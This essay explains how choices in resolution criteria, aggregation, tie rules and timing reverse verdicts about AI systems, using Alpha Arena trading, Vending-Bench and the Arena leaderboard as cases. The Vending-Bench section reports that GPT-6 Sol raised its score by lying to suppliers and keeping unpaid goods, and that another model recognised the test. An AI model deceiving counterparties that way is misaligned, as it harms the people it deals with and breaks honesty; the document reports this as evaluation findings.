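# How small choices in resolution criteria reverse verdicts about AI systems

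## How a question about an AI system becomes a verdict

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding how a question, a bet or a comparison comes out. The term is most common among forecasters, who put probabilities on future events and later need someone to declare what happened. People who compare AI systems depend on the same kind of rule. A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) needs a rule for turning thousands of answers into one score, a leaderboard needs one for turning scores into ranks, and a law on powerful AI models needs one for determining which models it covers. These rules are often a few lines long, and changing one line can change the answer even if the systems don't change.

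A *specification* is the full set of choices used to answer a question about an AI system: what to measure, on which data, at what time, and what to do about ties and gaps. The resulting answer, such as "A beats B" or "this model is over the threshold", is a *verdict*.

### From a loose claim to a rule

Nobody can settle a bet on "model A is better than model B" without agreeing on what A must be better at, on whose tasks, by when, and according to whom. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", about the driverless-taxi company. "Expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those events come months apart. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, sets a harsher test, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could look ahead and answer the question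 definitively. A clairvoyant would struggle with "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?", because the question doesn't specify how to tell one type of AI goal from another.

People usually sharpen a question in steps. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* starts with "Will Congress do a good job?", narrows it to whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026, and then specifies the first update of a named newspaper's approval tracker after that date. The final version leaves almost nothing to argue about, but it measures approval rather than performance, and voters can disapprove of a legislature that does good work.

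Operationalization usually means replacing an idea with a procedure that gives a number. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a scheme from the social sciences that splits this work into levels. The first level is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by, say, "good at trading". Evaluators narrow this to an explicit definition, perhaps "ends a fixed period with more money, without human help". They then build instruments from the definition (a starting balance, a log, a formula), a step for which the paper reserves the word "operationalization". The instruments produce measurements. Separating the levels helps distinguish a disagreement about whether profit is the right thing to measure from one between people who agree on profit but disagree about which day to read the account.

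The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that each set of measuring operations defines its own concept, so length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal strictly ought to have separate names. As a theory of meaning, this is now considered extreme and outmoded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Bridgman conceded that in practice one name may cover two operations as long as they give the same numbers wherever both apply, and this concession has held up better. For example, if an account's balance only ever rises, its peak and final balance are the same, so "profit" can refer to either without ambiguity. Once the balance falls, the two numbers differ and "profit" becomes ambiguous.

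*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 benchmarks from the research literature, found that benchmark makers often gave no definition of what they were measuring or used a contested one. It also found that they rarely used statistical tests.

### The parts of a specification

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts a checklist from clinical trials for specifying exactly what an evaluation is trying to estimate. The checklist covers the metric, the population, the handling of data and the method of summarising. Verdicts about AI systems also depend on several other choices. Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay out on events, comes close to setting out all these choices in one place in *RETURNCOMP*, its terms for bets on which of two financial assets does better. Although the terms don't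 concern AI, almost every part of them has a counterpart in verdicts about AI systems.

The first step is to choose the **quantity** to compare. Kalshi lists five methods of comparison, including the difference in return and the difference in maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak). An asset with the higher return can easily have the worse drawdown.

The next choice is the **systems and data**, meaning which version of each model and which tasks count. Binette and Reiter give an example from a test of whether models follow formatting instructions. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7B Instruct succeeded on 80% and 45%. Mistral leads by 62.5% to 62% if half the questions are easy, but Llama leads if the share of easy questions is above 9/17, about 53%. Hardly anyone choosing test questions would argue that 50% easy questions is right and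 55% is wrong.

The **harness** is the software, prompts, tools and limits an evaluator uses to test a model. It can matter as much as the questions. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, found that four of twelve models ranked first under at least one of 26 ordinary set-ups. **Snapshot time** is when someone reads a changing score, and it needs a time of day as well as a date. Under Kalshi's terms, for example, a period ends at 11:59:59 PM Eastern Time on its last day.

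An **aggregation rule** then combines the many readings into one number. The arithmetic mean is so common that people forget it is a choice. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, ranked 54 models on ten public test scenarios, once by mean score and once by each model's worst score, and the two top fives had no model in common.

A **tie rule** can decide the verdict when scores are close. Suppose two assets return 5.004% and 5.001%. Kalshi rounds to two decimals by default, so the difference becomes zero. A contract on "above 0" then settles No, and a contract on "at least 0" settles Yes. Kalshi has also written two different tie rules for the Arena, a chatbot leaderboard. Under *TOPMODEL*, a tie goes to the model with the higher score, then to the one with more votes, then to the one released earlier. Under *TOPAI*, a tie for first place does not count as first place.

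Last, somebody has to publish the number. For cash-settled contracts, the US regulator's older guidance, the CFTC's *Economic Requirements Interpretative Statement*, asks for a price series that is reliable, acceptable, publicly available and timely. But a **source** can stop publishing, correct itself or change its method, so Metaculus tells question writers to name a fallback. Kalshi also has rules for each problem. It counts a correction only if it appears before the contract expires, replaces a discontinued benchmark with its official successor, and carries the last published price forward on a day without one. If missing data leave the outcome undetermined, Kalshi itself sets what one of its rule amendments calls a "fair payout allocation". In another filing, it undertakes that any new source would be objective and verifiable, and that it would announce the switch.

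Even a specification this long has gaps, which leave what metrologists call definitional uncertainty. The vocabulary of the JCGM, the international committee for guides in metrology, defines this as the uncertainty that comes from the finite amount of detail in the definition of the thing measured. It sets a practical minimum for a measurement's uncertainty, and lowering that minimum requires a different definition rather than better instruments.

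### Two agents and three days

Suppose two AI agents each trade with an account of 100. On three successive days, agent A's account holds 100, 180 and 120, and agent B's holds 100, 130 and 140. Which agent did better?

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak balance | 180 | 140 | A wins |
| Mean balance | 133.3 | 123.3 | A wins |
| Median balance | 120 | 130 | B wins |
| Final balance | 120 | 140 | B wins |
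| Lowest balance | 100 | 100 | Tie |

The mean and the median are both averages, but they give different verdicts because one very good day raises A's mean without changing its median. The verdict also depends on when the accounts are read, since A leads by 50 on the second day and B leads by 20 on the third. If the two readings come from different days, which can happen when two teams each report their own agent, either agent can win. A wins 180 to 140 when its second day is compared with B's third, and B wins 130 to 120 when its second day is compared with A's third. If the question is whether an agent was *ever* ahead, the answer is yes for both.

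Missing data can also reverse a verdict. Suppose A's log fails on the third day and the evaluator carries the last reading forward, as Kalshi does for market holidays. A's final balance is then recorded as 180, so A wins under the one rule that most people would have thought certain to favor B.

### When a verdict is robust

Write $S_c(A)$ for the score of A under specification $c$. Let $C$ be the set of *defensible* specifications, meaning those that a competent, neutral evaluator could have chosen before seeing the results. The verdict between A and B is robust over $C$ if the sign of

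$$S_c(A) - S_c(B)$$

is the same for every $c$ in $C$. A reversal is a pair of specifications in $C$ that give opposite winners. Ties fall in between: if A wins under some specifications and ties under the rest, the verdict is not robust, but nothing has reversed outright.

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) quantifies this. Let $N_+$ be the number of specifications under which A wins and $N_-$ the number under which B wins. The measure is the smaller of the two divided by the size of $C$. It is zero exactly when no reversal exists, and it cannot exceed one half. For the five rules in the table it is 2/5. The exact value deserves little weight, because anyone can change it by adding near-copies of one rule to the list. The finding that it is above zero is firmer, because two defensible rules that give opposite verdicts are enough to prove it.

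The size of the lead gives a quick check. Call the difference in scores $\Delta_c = S_c(A) - S_c(B)$, and let $c_0$ be the specification the evaluator actually used. Suppose that switching to any other $c$ in $C$ moves the difference by at most $d$. Then

$$\Delta_c \geq \Delta_{c_0} - d,$$

so if A's margin $\Delta_{c_0}$ is larger than $d$, the right-hand side is positive and A wins under every specification in $C$. What counts is movement in the *difference*. A stricter harness that costs both agents 20 points leaves the difference untouched. If all one knows is that each score can move by up to $e$, the two might move in opposite directions, and $d$ could be as large as $2e$.

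In the example, A's margin on the mean is 10. The difference rises to 40 on the peak and falls to −20 on the final balance, so $d$ is 30 and the check does not guarantee A's win. A margin above $d$ is sufficient but not necessary. If $C$ held only the peak and the mean, $d$ would still be 30, but A would win under both because switching to the peak increases its lead.

All of this depends on $C$, and choosing its members requires judgment. Psychologists have debated the same problem in multiverse analysis, in which researchers run a study's data through every reasonable set of analytic choices. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, write that those choices are often defensible but seldom rest on strong theory. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, distinguish options that are equivalent in principle, options that are not, and options whose equivalence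 is uncertain. They object that researchers treat options as interchangeable without checking. The same objection applies here, because a critic can make any verdict look fragile by filling $C$ with bad rules. If the question is which agent left its owner richer, peak balance does not belong in $C$, since A's owner no longer has the 180.

### Three causes of a changed verdict

*Sampling noise* is the most familiar reason a verdict can change. Running the agents again under the same specification may produce a different winner by chance alone. More runs or more test questions reduce this noise, and a confidence interval (a range expressing an estimate's statistical uncertainty) shows how much remains.

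A *different reading of the same quantity* changes the verdict even without random variation. An account's balance on Tuesday and its balance on Wednesday are both "the balance," and repeating either reading would not make them agree. To distinguish this effect from noise, an evaluator needs to know how often ranks swap when the protocol hardly changes. *RankShift* (2026), which compared 16 models that convert documents into text, measured such a baseline. Between closely related methods of matching output to the correct text, two models swapped order on a given page about 16.7% of the time. The study then tested whether swaps were more frequent between dissimilar methods, and concluded that the instability came from the protocol. One model rose eleven ranks when the method changed, and another fell eight.

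The third cause is that one name can refer to different quantities. Binette and Reiter show how easily this goes unnoticed. In their example, two programs sort 400 photographs of 40 people by identity. The F-score combines how many of a program's claimed matches are right with how many of the true matches it finds. On the full set, program A scores 0.87 and program B 0.73. Because labelling faces is slow, an evaluator might check only ten people chosen at random. On such samples B averages 0.90 and A still averages 0.87, and the evaluator would pick the worse program 66% of the time. Averaging over many samples of ten would make the wrong answer more certain, because an F-score on ten people measures an easier task than an F-score on forty. With ten people, there are far fewer chances to confuse one person with another.

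Whether a reversal comes from the second or third cause depends on the question being asked. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026), 7 of 15 pairs of language models changed order with the language of the test, and all seven reversals survived a correction for multiple testing. GPT-4o led GPT-5.4 by about 36 points in English but trailed it by about 11 in Spanish. For a buyer in Madrid, the two results measure different quantities and the English one is irrelevant, while for someone asking which model is better overall, they are partial measurements of the same quantity.

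Unstable verdicts often come both from variation within one scoring method and from mixing different methods. Li and colleagues compared three small models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, scoring either the answers a model wrote or which of the listed answers it rated most likely. Their measure of disagreement reached 47.9% for one pair of models when both methods were allowed, 36.1% with written answers alone, and zero with likelihoods alone. Much of the instability therefore arose within written-answer scoring, and the rest came from mixing the two methods.

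### A fair settlement and good evidence

Suppose two people bet on the invented agents and agree to settle by the balance at noon on the third day. B's backer wins, and A's backer has no grounds for complaint, having known the terms and been able to allow for a late fall. A fair bet requires terms that both sides know beforehand and a source that neither can manipulate, which is why Kalshi bars the staff of the organisations that publish its reference prices from trading on them. The bet can be fair even if the noon balance is a poor measure of which agent trades better.

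The payout is weak evidence of which agent trades better, because B had 20 more than A at one moment and 50 less a day earlier. Fixing the rule in advance helps a little, because it stops an evaluator from choosing a rule to suit the results, but it does not make that rule representative of the others available at the time. In the extreme case, a tie-break awards the bet to the model with the earlier release date, which settles the bet fairly but provides no information about which model is better.

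*Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways" among the ways a question can miss the uncertainty its author had in mind. Metaculus has moderators check that a question's headline implies neither more nor less than its criteria. This check matters most once a verdict spreads, because people repeat "B beat A" without mentioning that the criteria used the noon balance on day three.

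Good evidence can be a poor basis for a contract. A panel of experienced traders who read both agents' complete logs would probably learn more about them than any single account balance could show, but few people would want to bet on the panel's decision.

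## Trading and shop-keeping agents: peak, final or worst balance

In October 2025, six language models began trading cryptocurrency with real money, and anyone could watch their balances for seventeen days. One model was far ahead midway through, but another was ahead at the end, as with the two invented agents above. Tests in which agents run a vending machine have a related problem, because each agent gets several runs and someone has to decide how to combine the results.

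### Alpha Arena's first season

The contest was Alpha Arena, run by the US research firm Nof1, whose post *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* gives the fullest account of its design. Four American models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two Chinese ones (Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.1) each started with $10,000 on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange. They traded perpetual futures on six coins. These contracts have no expiry date and let a trader bet on a price rise or fall with borrowed money. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its own account, then placed an order or held. The models got no news and no human help.

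Nof1 gave each model the sole goal of maximizing net profit. It also showed each model its Sharpe ratio (excess return divided by volatility) to discourage risky behavior, which may be why AI World reported the goal as risk-adjusted returns. A model could lead on profit and trail on risk-adjusted returns, or the reverse.

Only two models ever looked likely to win. ShiZhen AI's *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* (2025) recorded the standings early on, ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* gave them after nine days, and Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025) gives them for 31 October. The closing balances come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* (2025).

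| Reading | Qwen3 Max | DeepSeek V3.1 | Leader | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October, 18:00 | $13,242 | $12,246 | Qwen by $996 | ShiZhen AI |
| After nine days (26–27 October) | $18,014 | $22,031 | DeepSeek by $4,017 | ForkLog |
| 31 October | $13,121 | $14,764 | DeepSeek by $1,643 | Datawallet |
| Close, 3 November | $12,231 | $10,489 | Qwen by $1,742 | ForkLog |

Qwen won on final profit, returning about 22.3% against DeepSeek's 4.89%, but DeepSeek won on peak balance. ForkLog put DeepSeek's best gain at over $13,000, so its account must have passed $23,000. No published figure for Qwen's account comes close, though *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* both report that Qwen had more than doubled its money around 27 October.

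DeepSeek probably spent longer in the lead too, but four readings aren't enough to prove it, and each model was ahead at two of them. The best evidence is that the firm's founder wrote, in a post ForkLog reproduced, that Qwen "pulled ahead at the very end". That suggests DeepSeek led for most of the final week, but it is little evidence about the first week.

Qwen wins on at least one version of risk-adjusted return, the return divided by the maximum drawdown. DeepSeek fell from at least $22,031 to $10,489, a drop of at least 52%, so its 4.89% return gives a ratio of at most 0.09. Qwen's exact peak is unknown, but an account can't lose more than 100% of its value, so Qwen's ratio is at least 0.22.

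The Sharpe ratio is harder to calculate because it requires the whole series of balances. ShiZhen AI reported a ratio of 0.030 for Qwen on 23 October, and Datawallet reported 0.42 for DeepSeek on 31 October, but these figures may not be comparable because they may use returns over different intervals. A Sharpe ratio computed from daily returns is about 22 times one computed from three-minute returns, since a day has 480 three-minute intervals and the ratio grows with the square root of the interval's length.

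Adding trading fees back wouldn't help DeepSeek. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees according to Protos, and DeepSeek had paid only $568 by 31 October.

The reversal between peak and final balance did happen. But peak balance may not have been a defensible way to pick the winner, because the models were instructed to make money and neither owner could bank the October high. Questions about peaks can still be useful. Ross notes that Polymarket, a betting site, offered contracts both on the contest's biggest winner and on whether any model would hit $50,000. A model could have reached $50,000, resolving the second contract as "yes", and then lost everything.

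### Closing times and the two closing tables

An example in Nof1's post suggests how much the hour of closing could matter. At 10:10 a.m. Eastern Time on 19 October, Claude's account held $10,259. Less than sixteen hours later it held $12,296, mostly because Claude had bet on bitcoin with 20 times leverage and bitcoin had risen by under 3%. Claude's open positions then came to about $91,000, more than seven times its account. A 2% fall in the price of its coins would have cost it about $1,800, slightly more than Qwen's margin of victory over DeepSeek two weeks later.

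Reports disagree about when the contest started and finished, mostly because of time zones. Nof1 set the close for 5 p.m. Eastern Time on Monday 3 November, which was 6 a.m. on Tuesday in Hong Kong. Asianet Newsable, following a Hong Kong newspaper, therefore says it ended on Tuesday. Claude's prompts included a count of minutes since trading began, and counting back gives a start of 6:11 p.m. Eastern on 17 October, which was already the morning of the 18th in Hong Kong. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* gives a start date of 18 October and a length of 17 days, which is right to within a quarter of an hour. Time zones can't explain the end date of 5 November in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* (2025), which is timestamped 11:30 UTC on 4 November.

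The Protos and ForkLog figures for the agents that lost money are harder to reconcile. Protos published profits and losses at the close, so subtracting each loss from the $10,000 starting balance gives a final balance to compare with ForkLog's.

| Model | Protos | ForkLog | ForkLog minus Protos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 | −$1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 | $0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 | −$1,120 |
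| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 | −$1,261 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 | +$1,116 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 | +$393 |

Grok is $1,140 ahead of Gemini in one column and $1,237 behind it in the other. Swapped labels could explain this reversal, since each outlet's Grok figure is close to the other's Gemini figure, but they wouldn't explain why the balances for Claude and GPT-5 also differ.

Timing is a better candidate, though I would not call it established, might be the honest reaction of anyone looking at these numbers.

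An account that holds only cash stays still while one with open positions moves with the market. If Qwen and DeepSeek had already closed all their positions and the other four had not, two readings a few hours apart would produce this pattern. If the market fell between the readings, that would also explain the direction of the difference for Claude, which rarely bet on falls, and for GPT-5 and Gemini, which often did. It would explain Grok only if Grok was betting on a rise. ForkLog took its list from the founder and remarked that the contest's own website showed "an even bleaker picture", so there were apparently two sets of official figures. The published numbers don't settle which order is right. Hyperliquid's trading records are public, so someone could reconstruct all six accounts at 5 p.m., but they would still need a rule for valuing open positions.

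The discrepancy nearly changed the outcome of bets on the biggest loser. GPT-5 is last in both columns, but Grok is $1,736 above it in one and only $82 above in the other. Ross had bet a dollar on Grok finishing last, at odds of 1%, because a simple forecasting model put the chance at 9%.

### Skill and luck in one season

Nof1 warned during the contest that early successes might be luck and that a single run could not establish a permanent best trading model. In trials, it had seen the rankings change between runs and had found the models very sensitive to small prompt changes.

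Ross tested whether luck could explain the results by simulating a trader that bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of the simulations did as well as the best model had done by late October. If six independent traders each had a 10% chance of doing that well, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The contestants traded the same six coins, so their results were not independent and the true figure is probably lower, but one spectacular result among six is still weak evidence of skill. By the end of the contest, the models' results looked no better than random trading.

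The season can't be repeated, which would be the natural remedy. *AlphaForgeBench* objects to live trading tests in general because nobody can rerun the same weeks of market history, and models make very different trades from one run to the next even with their randomness settings turned down. Nof1's founder promised to test several prompts in parallel in the next season, along with variants of each model. A later season moved to US shares with eight models, each again starting with $10,000.

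### Vending-Bench and the worst run

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. They had to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine and set prices. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The score was net worth at the end, counting cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. One person with no prior knowledge of the task also did it once, for five hours.

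| Contestant | Mean net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |

Two models beat the human on the mean, but no model's worst run comes within $350 of the human's only run. The claim "AI beats the human" therefore fails if models are judged by their worst run. That comparison is lopsided, as Backlund and Petersson acknowledge, because the human has one run and each model has five. If the human and a model were equally good, so that their six results were draws from the same distribution, the human would still beat the model's worst run five times in six. The participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played, which may well be true but was not tested with further runs.

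The worst run also has an odd way of treating failure. Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in one run out of five and gave up within days in the rest, which cost it little more than the daily fees. Its worst result equals Sonnet's and beats that of o3-mini, which increased its net worth in four runs out of five. (Sonnet managed three, so o3-mini would beat Sonnet too if the rule were the share of runs that made money.)

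Whether to compare total or daily gains is a less visible choice. The simulation limited messages, not days, so contestants reached different dates. The human gained $344 in 67 days, about $5.14 a day. o3-mini gained $407, but that is $4.73 a day even if one counts only the average of 86 days before its sales stopped. o3-mini therefore narrowly beats the human on total gain but loses on daily gain, while Sonnet still wins easily.

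### Version 2 counts only money in the bank

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* fixes each run at one simulated year and scores each model by its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. The prompt tells agents that only this balance counts, not unrealized profits, so stock in the storeroom and coins still in the machine no longer add to the score. The old rule would have ranked an agent with $9,000 in the bank and $500 of good stock above one with $9,100 and no stock, but the new rule would rank it below.

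The old rule counted unsold stock toward the score, which was a good reason to change it. In Sonnet's best run under that rule, the model kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from storage, so its stock kept growing. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and the human had roughly as much cash as Sonnet. Most of Sonnet's lead over the human was evidently not in cash, though it would be a little unfair to apply the new rule to those runs because the scoring instructions were less clear then.

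A bank balance also leaves out how an agent made its money and how much it cost to run. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, partly by lying to suppliers and keeping goods it had not paid for. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and never lied. A run cost $104 in fees with Sol and $810 with Astra. Subtracting these fees cuts Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380, but dividing the balance by the fees puts Sol far ahead.

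In the same tests, two lower-ranked models did swap places. When each model ran its own machine alone, Grok 4.7 beat Claude Opus 5.5 by $10,537 to $9,235, which Andon Labs called the first time a Grok model had beaten the newest Claude Opus. When the models competed at one location, Opus led by $8,094 to $7,930, a small margin from only four games.

*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, had Gemini 4 Carbon leading by mid-November 2026 with $16,484, followed by Astra. Carbon's lead of $970 is smaller than the ±$1,074 that Andon Labs gives for Astra's score. Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth with $9,628. It had recognized the test, remembered details from the original paper and suspected traps everywhere. It placed small orders at poor prices, but its caution explains only part of the result.

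The leaderboard also lets readers switch from the arithmetic to the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. Runs of $4,000 and $16,000 have an arithmetic mean of $10,000 and a geometric mean of $8,000, so they rank above two runs of $9,000 on the arithmetic mean but below them on the geometric mean. Switching could reverse the order of Claude Opus 5 ($11,182 ± $2,094) and Claude Opus 4.7 ($10,937 ± $1,181). The geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean by roughly the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean. By this estimate, Opus 5 stays ahead if the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, but Opus 4.7 overtakes it if they are standard errors of the mean, because the standard deviations would then be more than twice the ± figures.

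Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, nearly four times Carbon's score. In 2025, a model beat a beginner's single attempt by a wide margin. Much better models in late 2026 are far behind the human figure, but that comparison uses a different simulation and an estimate of skilled play.

### For and against the final balance

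The final balance has a lot going for it. It is what the organizers of both tests told the agents to maximize, and once the date is fixed nobody can pick a flattering day afterward. The peak is worse than it looks, because it pays for volatility. Take a trader without skill, whose gains follow a random walk with volatility $\sigma$. After a time $T$ the expected final gain is zero, but the expected peak gain is

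$$\sigma\sqrt{2T/\pi}.$$

Doubling the size of every bet doubles $\sigma$, and with it the expected peak, without making the trader any better.

Skill shows up slowly in a final balance. If a trader's annual gain has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then after $T$ years the expected gain is $\mu T$ and the typical size of the luck is $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. Their ratio is $(\mu/\sigma)\sqrt{T}$. After 17 days, a trader with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good, would have an expected gain of only about 0.22 standard deviations. Reaching two standard deviations would take four years. Announcing the closing date in advance makes the contest fair, but Qwen's win still depends heavily on that date.

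A short horizon can also favor agents that do very little. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on three models that had each started five real businesses with $1,000 per business. The revenues come from *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), and the other columns follow from the results of the individual businesses.

| Model | Mean profit | Median | Worst business | Revenue |
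|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$89 | −$64 | −$254 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$203 | −$134 | −$503 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$256 | −$273 | −$311 | $128 |

Astra ranked first on profit without selling anything. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales and ranked first on revenue, second on mean profit, and last when the models are compared by their worst-performing business. An agent that left all five accounts alone would have beaten all three models on profit. Over 77 hours, advertising is mostly a cost, and any customers it brings in later aren't counted.

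## The Arena leaderboard and the bets settled on it

Polymarket, the betting site with contracts on the trading contest, also takes bets on which company has the best AI model. It settles many of them using Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched the site as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena for a while. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes before seeing their names. Contrary Research reported over 3.5 million votes by September 2025, and Arena (2026) counted 9.2 million votes on 427 models for its text board on 22 November 2026.

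Each vote records one person's preference between two answers. Turning these votes into the verdict "Google has the best AI model" takes many choices. Arena makes some of them, and whoever writes the bet makes the rest.

### From votes to scores

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. Each AI model has a score $R$, and the chance that A wins a vote against B depends only on the difference between their scores:

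$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

Arena then finds the scores that make the actual votes as probable as possible. These scores let Arena compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A beats C in 60% of votes and B beats C in 55%, the formula puts A about 70 points above C and B about 35 points above C, so A should beat B about 55% of the time.

Differences at the top of the board are much smaller. In mid-October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,451 points and a version of Claude Opus 4.1 second with 1,446. A lead of 5 points gives

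$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-5/400}} \approx 0.507,$$

so voters should prefer the leader 50.7% of the time. Telling that apart from a coin toss at the usual 95% level would take about 18,500 direct votes between the two models. Arena can manage with fewer because each model's votes against other opponents also count, but a lead this size is still hard to establish.

Arena voters can also declare a tie. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules from the site's developers for handling ties. The usual rule counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, and the alternative drops ties.

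The two rules can rank models differently, and a neutral evaluator could choose either. Suppose X and Y have each fought 100 battles, all against Z. X has 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, while Y has 35 wins, 20 losses and 45 ties. If ties count as half a win, X scores 60% and Y scores 57.5%. If ties don't count, X scores 62.5% and Y scores 63.6%. The effect may be smaller for real models, because they face many opponents.

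### Style control

Voters like long answers with headings and bullet points. In 2024, the group then running the site tried to separate that taste from the quality of the content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, which adds four style features to the regression: length, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that A wins becomes

$$\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

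Here $\beta$ is a model's strength before Arena rescales it into a score, each $z$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each $\gamma$ measures how strongly that feature sways voters. For length, $z$ starts as the difference in tokens (word fragments) divided by the two answers' combined tokens. A 20-token gap gives 0.02 when the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS then normalized these values to make the coefficients comparable.

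Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. The next largest was 0.031, for lists. By the formula above, one extra unit of normalized length raises an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
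| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

On the same votes, Grok-2 mini ranked ten places above Claude 3 Opus without style control and eight places below it with control for all four style features. Opus's rank also depended on which features were controlled for, rising to eighth with formatting alone but only to fourteenth with length alone. The top of the table changed less. ChatGPT-4o kept first place throughout, though on the harder prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up from second to share it.

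Neither setting is clearly better. Without style control, a developer can gain points by training a model to write more, but with it, a model may lose credit for length that helps. In LMSYS's example, working through the steps of a reasoning question makes an answer both longer and better. The regression captures only the association between length and winning, so it may attribute some of the quality to style. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomized trials.

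Arena later made style control the default on its text board, though readers can still turn it off. The switch probably came before 14 July 2025, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) goes back to that date and doesn't list it. It had evidently happened by 26 August 2025, when Arena announced that the search board would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores because style has different effects there.

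Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025) contains a copy of the board from 12 June 2025 with both rankings. Google's best model was first in each. An xAI model tied for third without style control and was eighth with it.

### Shared ranks and rank spreads

Arena has also changed what its rank column means. Models used to be able to share a rank, because a model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. Four models were therefore ranked first on the October 2025 board, with scores from 1,441 to 1,451. Anthropic could truthfully claim first place that week, although its score was five points below Google's.

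Under the old rule, having fewer votes could help a model's rank. GPT-4.5 Preview shared first place with 1,441 points from about 14,600 votes, while ChatGPT-4o ranked second with 1,440 points from about 40,000 votes. The difference in votes probably mattered more than the one-point difference in score, because more votes narrow a model's interval, and a narrower interval is less likely to overlap the leader's. Arena had also widened its intervals in July 2025 by giving less weight to the most common match-ups, and it expected more shared ranks as a result.

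Sometime between mid-October and early December 2025, Arena switched to a unique "raw rank", which simply orders models by score. It moved the uncertainty into a second figure, the rank spread. As Arena defines it, a model's best possible rank is

$$1 + \#\{\text{models whose interval lies wholly above its own}\},$$

and its worst possible rank is

$$1 + \#\{\text{other models whose upper end is above its lower end}\}.$$

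The best possible rank is therefore the old shared rank. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), a copy of the leaderboard from 5 December, provides an example.

| Company | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,491 | 1,484 to 1,498 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| xAI | 1,481 | 1,474 to 1,488 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Anthropic | 1,471 | 1,463 to 1,479 | 3 | 2 to 6 |

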